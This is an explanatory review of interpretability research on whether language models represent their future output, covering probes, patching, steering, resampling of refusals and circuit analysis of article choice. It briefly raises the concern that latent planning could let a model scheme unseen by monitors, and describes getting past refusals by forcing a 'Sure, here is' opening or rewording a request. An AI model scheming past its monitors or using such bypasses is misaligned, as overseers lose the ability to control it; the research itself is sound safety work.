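# Do language models represent where a response is heading before committing to it?

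## What would it mean for a model to know where its response is heading?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It writes a reply one small piece at a time, adding each piece to the text it continues from. People usually have some notion of where a sentence will end before they start saying it. Since about 2023, researchers have tested whether language models have something comparable. They check whether the numbers inside a model, when it produces the first words of a reply, already carry information about words, answers or refusals that come much later. One practical concern, raised in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), is that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting the monitors that watch it. The answer also affects what developers can expect of safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful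 requests.

### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Models differ in how they split words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on bringing these methods to non-experts, mentions that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each revise it. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state. Inside each layer, a component called attention lets a position draw on the hidden states of earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next. After "The Colosseum is in", most of the probability should go to "Rome".

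A separate step then picks the token. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

A plan could persist from one run of the model to the next even though only the text passes between them. Because no position can draw on later ones, adding tokens at the end does not change the hidden states at earlier positions. When the model produces the fiftieth token of its answer, attention can still retrieve whatever the model computed at the end of the question.

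### Why writing one token at a time does not settle the matter

Suppose a sentence has only three possible endings: "an accountant" with probability 0.5, "an auditor" with 0.2 and "a clerk" with 0.3. A program that picks one word at a time can reproduce these odds exactly. It picks "an" with probability 0.7, and after "an" it picks "accountant" five times in seven, which gives 0.5 again. The same trick works for responses of any length, because the chain rule of probability splits the probability of a whole sequence into next-token steps:

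P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The 0.7 probability for "an" is a sum over the nouns that could follow it. A model that reaches the correct number for the right reason has considered those nouns before writing any of them.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) starts from a function that scores complete responses and derives the next-token scores that would produce the same distribution. Each token's score is the reward for the token itself plus a term that pools the scores of every continuation still possible after it, so an ideal next-token predictor takes later tokens into account by construction.

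Trained models, however, are not ideal predictors. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept the chain-rule argument but object that it concerns only what a next-token predictor can express. Training may fail to find the predictor that looks ahead, and it does fail on a simple path-finding task they built. A model also does a fixed amount of processing on each token, as *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) stresses, so processing that helps with a later token may leave less for the current one. Neither the output format nor the mathematics reveals what a given model has learned, so researchers have to examine its hidden states.

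### Reading hidden states and changing them

Lincroft and colleagues divide the available techniques into two groups. Observational techniques show what the model represents by reading its internal state without changing it, while interventional techniques show what the model uses by changing that state and measuring the effect on the output.

A probe is an observational tool, a small and usually linear classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from hidden states. To build one for refusals, the researcher runs the model on many requests, saves the hidden state at a chosen position (such as the last token of the request), labels each state by whether the finished reply was a refusal, and fits the classifier on part of the data. If it predicts the remaining cases well above chance, the property is decodable at that position. But a property can be decodable without the model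 planning ahead. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably recover many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. Similarly, a refusal probe might respond only to the topic of the request, which can predict refusal well enough without any representation of the reply. The training text also matters. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on finished answers, where the behaviour is already in the text, are poor at predicting whether it will appear in an unfinished reply.

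*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure for an intervention called activation patching. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark that the model uses. Repeating this over layers and positions maps where the information is. Restoring a behaviour by copying a state in shows that the state was sufficient, whereas breaking the behaviour shows that the original state was necessary, and neither result implies the other. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts,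 and it can make a component look less important than it is, because some models contain backup components that take over when a researcher disables the main one.

Steering changes a model's hidden states without copying from a second run. The researcher adds a vector, often the average difference in hidden states between texts that show some property and texts that lack it, or uses an auxiliary network to break the hidden state into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept, and turns a single feature up or down. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), suppressing the concept "rabbit" before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet made the line end in "habit". Strong enough steering damages any output, so Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, don't count a case as planning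 if the steered model writes nonsense. Steering that has no effect also proves little, because steering works for some concepts, prompts and strengths and fails for others. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used the hidden states of the first few tokens to predict, moderately well, whether steering would work.

### Four claims of increasing strength

Hanna and Ameisen gave models of the Qwen-3 family the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to choose an article that agrees with a noun it has not yet written. This is about the simplest case in which looking ahead could help. It can also illustrate four claims that people often conflate when they say a model "knows" what is coming.

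The weakest claim is that "accountant" can be decoded from the hidden state at "is". A probe can establish this if it beats a baseline that uses only the surface features of the prompt.

Forward planning means that the hidden state contains a representation of "accountant" that causes the model to produce the word later. A probe cannot show this, since probes can pick up information that the model never uses. The researcher has to remove or weaken the representation and check that "accountant" no longer appears, or strengthen it and check that the word appears more often.

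Backward planning also requires the same representation to make the model write a context into which the planned word fits. For example, removing the representation of "accountant" should lower the probability of "an". Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as early as "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the example shows forward planning at most. They reserve the term "latent planning" for cases that meet the conditions for both forward and backward planning.

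Researchers do not all define planning the same way. Nainani and colleagues require that suppressing a feature change the next token, change at least one more token before the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output. Taken literally, that test excludes "an accountant", because no token comes between the article and the noun. Disagreements about whether a model plans can therefore come from different definitions as well as from different findings about the model.

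The last claim is commitment, which means that from some point in the response onwards, resampled continuations nearly always reach the same outcome. This is the strongest claim about the outcome, because a planned word may still not appear if sampling happens to pick another. However, it does not imply the other claims. A reply that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't" will almost certainly end as a refusal simply because of the words already written. Commitment is a property of the distribution of possible texts, so a researcher can measure it without examining the model's internals.

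### Counting continuations

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key, and the model replies, "Most office cabinets use a simple lock, but because I have no way to tell whose cabinet this is, I can't explain how to open it." A researcher could cut this reply off at several places, have the model finish it eight times from each, and count the refusals.

| Text the model continues from | Refusals out of 8 |
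|---|---|
| The request alone | 4 |
| "Most office cabinets" | 3 |
| "… use a simple lock," | 2 |
| "… but because I have no way to tell whose cabinet this is," | 8 |
| "… I can't explain how to open it." | 8 |

The request alone didn't determine whether the model would help or refuse, and the opening words of the reply leaned towards helping. The model committed to refusing somewhere in the clause about ownership, before the words "I can't". Cutting the reply after every token would show more precisely where.

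Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced a token-by-token version of this analysis, using GPT-3.5. They found "forking tokens", single tokens after which the distribution of outcomes changes abruptly. Some were only punctuation marks. They had argued beforehand that such forks would suggest the model settles the outcome as it samples, with no plan for the final response. Kortukov and colleagues applied resampling to behaviours including refusal, generating ten continuations after every sentence. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to mixed outcomes, so for the remaining prompts the outcome was effectively fixed before the first token. In one of their examples, the model complied in 70% of continuations when its first sentence began with "Okay" and in 40% when it began with "Alright". Each figure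 comes from only ten continuations, so chance alone could produce that gap.

Eight responses is a small sample, too. If a model refuses 90% of the time from some prefix, all eight will be refusals in 43% of trials. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) also draw eight final responses for the broad measurements in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, but they draw 100 to test whether a particular passage changed the outcome. They call the outcome "locked" if at most 5% or at least 95% of those 100 are refusals.

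Resampling is informative only when the continuations are sampled randomly. Under greedy decoding, the model reproduces the same ending from every cut, so all eight continuations agree everywhere, regardless of when the model committed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid this problem for yes-or-no questions by computing the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers at each position. They date commitment to the first position where the eventual answer leads by a set margin and then keeps the lead until it appears in the text. That answer may be wrong, because commitment concerns only what the model will output. When they steered the hidden states, the model's preference between the answers shifted, but the written answer did not reliably flip.

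### What a refusal might rest on

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to decline dangerous requests, typically with a sentence like "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes how this training traditionally taught models to sort requests into those they should answer fully and those they should refuse. The paper shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's model o3 answered the one phrased as an engineering problem and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". The refusal must therefore have depended on the wording of the request.

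A refusal might instead depend on its own opening words. If training has mainly made the model likely to begin with "I'm sorry", someone may get past the refusal by forcing the reply to begin with "Sure, here is". Researchers call this weakness shallow alignment. Or the refusal might depend on a forecast of what the finished answer would contain or cause. That kind of refusal should hold up better against both a reworded request and a forced opening, because neither changes what the full answer would give away.

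Yuan and colleagues moved the training in that direction. Their method scores the finished answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores, so a clearly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. A model could learn to get a high reward by forecasting its answer, but it could also do so merely by sorting requests more finely.

When a model plans a rhyme, the effect is visible because the rhyme appears at the end of the line. If a forecast of harmful content leads to a refusal, that content never appears, so the tests for planning do not carry over directly. To detect such a forecast, a researcher would have to change it while keeping the request and the opening words fixed, and see whether the model still refuses.

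## What can be read from a model's activations about text it has not yet written?

Simple probes of a model's hidden states can't recover the exact words of ordinary prose more than about eight tokens ahead. But probes can often predict broader properties of a reply, such as its length or whether its answer will be correct, before the model has written any of it. It is harder to tell where this information comes from, because a probe may succeed using only information from the prompt.

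### Individual tokens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much a single hidden state reveals about tokens beyond the next one. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. In their example, the model continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to favour "New", the next token, but the question is whether it also contains information about "York".

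They first trained a linear map to predict, from the hidden state at "in", the final-layer hidden state that the model would compute a few tokens later, and used the model's own output layer to convert that prediction into a token. Another version mapped the hidden state directly to the vocabulary. They used 100,000 positions from the Pile as training data, a large text collection that GPT-J was also trained on.

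They also used activation patching, transplanting the hidden state at "in" into the last token of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and checking whether the model would then write "New York City". This works better with some prompts than with others, so they trained an artificial prompt of ten vectors for the purpose.

The trained prompt and hidden states from the middle layers gave the best results. Accuracy on later tokens peaked at over 48%, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. Accuracy also rose sharply with the probability GPT-J assigned to its next token. For the token after that, accuracy was 26% when this probability was below 30%, and 95% when it was above 90%.

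These figures probably overstate what one hidden state contains. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token of the real text, which leaves out many of the harder cases. To score the transplant on "York", they first added "New" to the text, so the model could use that word as well as the transplanted state. The bigram baseline only partly corrects for this, because GPT-J is much better than a bigram model at guessing what follows "New".

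A more recent experiment avoids both problems. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) measured how far ahead probes can predict in ordinary text, as a control for their work on rhyme. They had models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families continue 1,200 passages from the Pile. For each layer and distance, they trained a linear probe to predict the token the model would write that many positions later, and counted a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, probes at every layer of all three models did no better than a unigram baseline, which ignores the context and guesses the most frequent tokens.

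Each accuracy figure rests on about 21,000 predictions, so sampling noise doesn't explain the result. But 1,000 training passages is a small number for a classifier that must choose among a whole vocabulary, and it could have missed a weak signal. The result also doesn't set a general limit on how far ahead hidden states carry information. Ma and Rui found far higher accuracy in rhyming couplets, where the rhyme word came eight tokens later on average.

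### Measuring the horizon without probes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, also found that the horizon depends on the task. They did not use probes, objecting that a probe's score depends on what the probe learned in training and how complex the target is, as well as on what the hidden state contains. A lower score for a distant token therefore need not mean that the hidden state contains less about it.

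Their method compares two blocks of hidden states, such as those the model computes on the prompt and those it computes a few tokens into its output. An auxiliary network compresses each block into a single code from a fixed list, and learns to do this in such a way that it can roughly reconstruct the block from the code. The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together across a dataset and calculate the mutual information:

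I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here a and b are the codes for the two blocks, and the sum runs over all pairs of codes. Suppose each block has two equally common codes. If code 1 in the prompt always goes with code 1 in the output, and code 2 with code 2, then each of these pairs has a probability of 0.5. The fraction is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, and with logarithms to base 2 the mutual information is 1 bit. If the codes are unrelated, all four pairs have a probability of 0.25, the fraction is 1 and the mutual information is zero. Repeating the calculation for output further from the prompt shows how quickly the mutual information falls.

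The absolute values of mutual information mean little, because compression discards information and the number of codes limits how high the values can be. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compare values only within the same experiment. They also do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

In tests of the method on an artificial grammar, path-finding problems and natural text, the hidden states before the output retained information about tokens beyond the next one when a task required a longer horizon. When local syntax was enough, the information was concentrated near the next token. The models also preserved information about correct continuations they did not go on to write, and how much they preserved varied with task difficulty and model quality. In a path-finding problem with two valid routes, for example, the hidden states could carry information about both,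 although the model writes only one.

If so, a decodable continuation is not necessarily one the model has settled on. Another, less interesting explanation is that both routes follow from the map in the prompt. A model that represents the map well will have hidden states that contain information about both routes, whether or not it has compared them.

### Does the horizon grow as the model writes?

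In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) suggest that a model's foresight improves as its own text accumulates. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of random adults in the UK, 60 guesses in a row, and repeated this with 69 different starting numbers. They then used regressions to predict a later guess from an earlier hidden state. Over the whole list, the fit got much worse as the distance between the two grew, much as in the experiments on ordinary text. But when they fixed the distance at eight tokens, or about three guesses, the fit improved as the list went on. The share of variance explained (R²) rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

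They explain this by saying that a human-written prompt differs from anything the model would have written. At first, many continuations are plausible, and the model relies on general expectations that may not suit the task. The model's own text gradually narrows the range, so its plan shifts for a while and then stabilises. An early hidden state would therefore predict later tokens poorly because the plan has since changed, even if the model had a plan all along.

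A second experiment gives this account mixed support. The models continued a list of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve. When the mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but it averaged 9.4 when Llama had generated the list itself. In Qwen, the source of the list made no significant difference for any of the seven means tested.

Repetition may explain the rising fit in the height experiment more simply. Yan and colleagues used greedy decoding, which often makes models repeat themselves, and the next item in a repeating list is easy to predict from the earlier ones. A regression on the previous guesses alone would show how much of the fit comes from this. Each regression at a given position also had only 69 examples for at least 3,584 input values, so it could fit those examples closely and still do badly on new ones. The form of regression they used limits this problem but doesn't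 remove it.

### Properties of the whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, studied properties of entire responses rather than individual tokens. They used four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and the corresponding base models, which have not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They chose six properties that the first token of a response cannot reveal.

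| Property | What the model has to do | What the probe predicts | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Follow a general instruction | Number of tokens | – |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | Number of steps | – |
| Story character | Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals appears | 25% |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain, then choose an option | Which of five options it chooses | 20% |
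| Answer confidence | Answer a difficult multiple-choice question | Whether the answer is correct | 50% |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then take a position | Whether the position matches the facts | 50% |

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. Dong and colleagues excluded stories that named the animal in the first two words and responses that opened with the answer. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the chat models and less strongly in the base models. For the other four properties, probes on both kinds of model performed better than chance. They still did when trained on one dataset and tested on another, although accuracy fell.

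Dong and colleagues compared scores for response length and story characters across four families of models, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Scores rose with size within each family, but a larger model from one family did not reliably beat a smaller one from another.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better. The probes were far more accurate, which they take as a sign that models encode more about their responses than they can report. But the comparison somewhat favors the probes, because the models had to give their estimates in tokens, and the researchers compared each estimate with a response the model had written earlier, to a prompt that did not ask for an estimate.

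Dong and colleagues also tracked how well probes predicted two properties, the story character and the correctness of the answer, over the course of a response. Accuracy was high at the start, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, then concentrates on local wording, and finally converges on the outcome as the context builds up. The recovery is easy to explain without a plan, because the text just before the animal's name often narrows down what the animal could be. The dip may partly come from the training data, which combined hidden states from the end of the prompt with states from responses cut off several tokens before the key information. If most of these cuts came late, the probes had few examples from the middle of a response and might do worse there for that reason alone. Because the data included these partial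 responses, the main scores also do not show how much can be predicted from the prompt alone.

### Length and the instruction to be long

*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains models to follow length instructions such as "write 100 words". It rewards a model for coming close to the target and also trains it to count the words in its own outputs. On LIFEBench, a test of length instructions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 53.8 to 80.6, compared with 70.9 for the reward alone.

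They then trained probes to predict the length of the finished response. At the first generated token, the early layers were almost useless, and the correlation with the actual length rose sharply around layer 10. At the last generated token, the probes could decode length from layer 2 onwards, but this involves no foresight because the text is complete by then and its length is the current position. The first-token result is closer to what Dong and colleagues reported, and suggests that the model has to do a fair amount of processing before its hidden states contain useful information about length.

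At both positions, the correlation was highest in the model trained with the new method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training improved the model's ability to plan the length of its responses. But if the test prompts specified a length, as the training prompts did, a hidden state that encoded only the requested length could produce the correlation. A model that followed length requests more closely would then show a higher correlation without any change in how it represents its future response. Comparing these results with predictions based on the requested length alone would settle this.

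The counting exercise by itself had almost no effect on behaviour, so learning to judge length evidently did not teach the models to control it. On LIFEBench, Llama-3.2-3B's score went from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B's from 46.0 to 46.8.

### How much do hidden states add to the text?

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, made the comparison missing from the studies of length. They gave four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, picked out 23,355 main events and labelled each by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the outside world. An event could have more than one label. Three people checked 30 of the stories and accepted 92% of the events by majority vote.

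At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of later events. Jung and colleagues then trained the same kind of classifier on embeddings of the text up to that point, which came from a separate model. The table gives the average precision of predictions for the next event. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the classifier ranks events that have a label above those that do not. The constant guess uses only how common each label is. The first two columns are calculated from the differences that Jung and colleagues report, and the text column uses the better of their two main text-based classifiers.

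| Model | Constant guess | Text only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The text alone accounts for more than half of the probes' improvement over a constant guess in every model, and about four-fifths in Qwen. Probes on hidden states did significantly better than the constant guess for at least the next four events in all four models, and for the next nine in Gemma. However, they did significantly better than predictions from the text only for the next event. A researcher who had compared the probes only with the constant guess would have concluded that the models' hidden states represent at least four upcoming events.

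The comparison might still overstate how much the hidden states add to the text, because a better text-based classifier could close the remaining gap. But the comparison does not show that the models lack information about later events. A story about two estranged sisters makes certain developments likely, and both the text and the hidden states reflect this. A model could use such expectations even if a reader can form them from the text too.

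Jung and colleagues also tried steering with the direction their probe used to predict changes between characters, adding it to OLMo's hidden states at every token. At the second-highest strength, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered the share by 24. In Gemma, where the probes were more accurate, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share at higher strengths, and much of the text degenerated. An accurate probe therefore doesn't necessarily provide a direction that controls the output. Even the OLMo result doesn't show that the hidden state at the end of one event determines the next, because the steering was applied throughout the story.

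### Other ways a probe can succeed

Dong and colleagues define planning so that a successful probe counts as evidence of it. They compare their classification probes with chance, which doesn't rule out that the probes were mostly classifying prompts. For example, a question that calls for a one-line answer will usually get one, and hard medical questions are more likely than easy ones to get wrong answers. In a sense, all the information in the hidden states at the end of a prompt comes from the prompt, so evidence of planning would need to show that the model has worked out something about its response that a simpler reading of the prompt would miss.

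*Before the Choice* (Sion, November 2026) identifies three sources from which a probe could reconstruct its target even if the model had not represented a future at all: the prompt, the model's choice, and the representations of the candidate answers the probe selects from. The paper's experiments use small artificial worlds. The prompt lists rules for moving between states, and Gemma-4-31B only has to answer whether move A or move B leads to the better reward. Sion tests whether a probe can identify, just before the model answers, the second state on the path the model will not choose.

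Sion first planned to have the probe predict the last state on the unchosen path. In all 300 pilot worlds, that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any path. After changing the target, Sion tested the probe on 293 pairs of worlds and counted a pair as correct only if the probe was right in both. The probe was right in 2.0% of pairs, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%, so even a probe that scored 15%, about five times chance, would have scored below it.

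The result is weak evidence about Gemma, however, because the probe could not even identify states that the prompt explicitly linked to a move. Sion had represented the candidates by their labels out of context. Representing them instead by the hidden states where the labels appear in the prompt raised the score to 69% on the development data. But each world had only two states at the relevant depth, one on each path, and a control that identified the state on the chosen path and picked the other one scored 82%. The probe could therefore have reached its score using only information about which path was chosen.

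The new candidate representations introduced another problem, because hidden states inside the prompt may already encode much of the world's structure. Sion therefore constructed pairs of worlds in which the chosen path stays the same and the relevant rules change only after the candidates have appeared. The candidates' hidden states are bit-for-bit identical in both worlds, but the correct answer differs. A method that relies only on the choice and the candidates must give the same answer in both, so it is right exactly half the time. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not significantly different from half (p = 0.18). The same probe could pick out a state on the chosen path from twelve candidates with 89% accuracy, so it was not generally insensitive.

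Gemma may still represent the continuation it does not write, since Sion tested only one model with one kind of probe, and the confidence interval runs from 48% to 56%. The result also does not directly contradict Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' finding about unused continuations, because mutual information can reflect anything that both blocks of hidden states take from the prompt.

### What each control rules out

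A text-only baseline controls for information in the prompt. If it also receives the model's choice, as Sion's did, it controls for simple ways of using that choice, though a weak baseline can miss a shortcut, as the success of the elimination strategy shows. Ordinary baselines are not quite enough to control for the candidate representations, so the researcher needs matched prompts like those Sion built.

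Researchers can test the probe itself by shuffling the labels across examples and training it again. If it does as well as before, the original score reflects the probe's flexibility or a flaw in the test, and the hidden states need not contain the property. Sion's original probe scored 2.0% with both correct and shuffled labels. Researchers also need to check the score expected by chance. In the matched worlds, Sion initially assumed that guessing would get both members of a pair right 25% of the time. Simulations showed that it could reach 50% if the two guesses tended to differ, and every one of those uninformative datasets would have counted as a discovery under the original rule.

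Testing on held-out prompts guards against a probe that has learned the peculiarities of particular prompts, but only if near-duplicates stay on the same side of the split. Jung and colleagues kept all samples from a story together, Sion kept all variants of a world together, and Dong and colleagues kept each response together with its cut-off versions. Dong and colleagues also tested their probes on a second dataset, which is a stricter check. Those tests make it unlikely that the probes had memorised examples, but they do not show that the hidden states contain more than could be inferred from a careful reading of the prompt, because a link between difficult questions and wrong answers will also carry over to a new dataset.

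### Does the model use what the probe finds?

These controls cannot settle that, because they leave the model's hidden states unchanged. Hanna and Ameisen object that most research on planning looks for signs of a goal inside the model, when planning also involves reasoning about how to reach it. To test this, they repeated Dong and colleagues' experiment with animals and added an intervention.

They gave models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. After keeping only the four most common animals, they trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that also runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7, close to the original result. It was nearly 0.6 for two of the Qwen-3 models and below 0.5 for the rest.

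Next, they paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and patched the second prompt's hidden states into the first prompt's last token at every layer. If the information the probe found determined the animal, the model should have written the second prompt's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested. In more than 70%, the animal stayed the same.

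The patch covered only one position, so the model could still attend to the original opening sentence and derive the original animal from it. A plan spread over several positions might also survive the intervention. Hanna and Ameisen concede that several features could be involved, and that all of them would have to be changed to see a strong effect. They also note that the intervention worked better on Llama than on the Qwen models. The experiment does show that, at least for most of these stories, the hidden state the probe reads is not enough to determine which animal appears.

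They doubt there is a plan elsewhere, because the words before the animal is named give little indication of which animal it will be. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written those words before settling on a fox.

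## Does a planned word change the words that come before it?

Unlike the story about the fox, the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" makes it useful for the model to select a noun early, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on that noun. If the model plans backward from the noun, changing its representation of "accountant" should also change the article.

Researchers have found in several families of models that a planned word can change the words before it when it is one or two tokens away. The best-known evidence for this effect over a whole line of text is less systematic and comes from rhyming couplets written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

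### The smallest case

A model could arrive at "an" in three steps. It infers from "handles financial records" that the person is an accountant, works out that "accountant" takes "an", and raises the probability of "an" above that of "a". It could also choose "an" without using the noun, for example if it has memorised a similar phrase. A correct "an" doesn't show which of these happened, but a model that writes "a" every time isn't using the noun to choose the article.

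Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, about three quarters of which called for "a". Each prompt began with one completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", because without it the models often didn't continue with an article at all. For each article, they measured recall, the share of prompts calling for that article on which the model predicted it.

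Recall of "a" was above 0.8 in every model. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always predicted "a", so their recall of "an" was zero. Recall of "an" rose steadily through the 4B and 8B models and exceeded 0.8 at 14B. When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the smaller models usually wrote the intended noun, so they could identify the noun but didn't use it to choose the article.

### Tracing the route to "an"

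To see whether the 14B model used the noun, Hanna and Ameisen needed to find the model's representation of "accountant". Each layer of a language model contains attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Individual MLP units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things.

A transcoder is a separate network trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It has far more internal units, called features, than the hidden state has numbers (163,840 features per layer for Qwen-3), but only a few are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose probability it directly raises or lowers.

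A feature circuit is a graph of how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. To build it, researchers replace every MLP with its transcoder and add a correction for the transcoder's error. They also fix the model's attention patterns and scaling factors at their values for that prompt. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of what earlier features contribute, so researchers can calculate exactly how much one feature directly adds to another. But the graph leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

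In the 14B model's circuit for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" are active at "is". They activate features that promote "an" and features that promote "acc", the beginning of the word. The "accountant" features seem to represent the word wherever it is relevant, including in texts where the model isn't planning to write it.

### Removing and amplifying the noun

The circuit is a hypothesis about the model, so Hanna and Ameisen tested it by intervening on planning features. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either promoted the planned word (or its beginning) or had that word in five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. They set these features' activations to zero on prompts where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five on prompts where it had chosen the wrong one.

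Setting the planning features to zero lowered the probability of "an", and multiplying them raised it sharply. This also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often get "an" wrong. Those two models had far fewer active planning features on the "an" prompts they failed than on the ones they got right, so they seem to fail partly because they don't represent the noun strongly enough in time. As a control, amplifying the same number of randomly chosen active features did not help, although removing them occasionally did some harm.

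The same result could come from a simpler mechanism, in which the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, without an intermediate step from the noun to its article, and some other mechanism promotes both articles whenever the sentence needs one. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that changing the planning features could affect the output only directly. Removing the planning features now impaired the model's choice of article less, and amplifying them made it worse as often as better. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "an".

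### Why "a" hardly changes

Neither intervention had much effect on prompts that called for "a". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the model defaulting to "a" because it is much more common than "an" in English. They say the planned noun matters most when the model has to overcome this default.

The result of removing features is hard to interpret because a model that no longer represents "biologist" falls back on "a", which is still correct, so the test can't show whether the noun had contributed. But this default doesn't explain why amplifying the features also failed to correct the models' answers on the few "a" prompts they had got wrong. On "an" prompts, more of the total influence in the circuit passed through planning features when the model was right than when it was wrong. On "a" prompts, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

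### Is "an accountant" just one long word?

Hanna and Ameisen use a second task to address the possible objection that the model stores "an accountant" as a single unit of several tokens. If it did, writing "an" would be no more remarkable than writing the first syllable of a long word. The second task uses prompts such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", where the model has to subtract before it can choose between "is" and "are". It is much less plausible that the model stores "is 1 cat" as a unit.

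On the prompts that called for "is", models below 4B failed, the 4B model scored just below chance, and models of 8B and above were always right. The small models could do the arithmetic but wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". As with the articles, changing the planning features affected only the rarer form, "is". The direct effects were again weak, though somewhat stronger than in the article task. This task is therefore better evidence against the single-unit objection than against a direct link between the planned word and the one before it.

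In the article task, when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the most accurate models still wrote the intended noun 30–40% of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". A model that had only stored "an accountant" as a unit should not do this.

The experiments also covered Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, and Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread".

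| Choice | Prompts | Recall of the rarer form | Effect of changing planning features |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | 458 | Above 0.8 at 14B | Strong for "an", almost none for "a" |
| "is" or "are" | 360 | Perfect from 8B | Clear for "is", none for "are" |
| "el" or "la" | 411 | Never above 0.6 | Little |
| Chinese measure word | 10 | – | Gave the expected word in up to 52% of cases |

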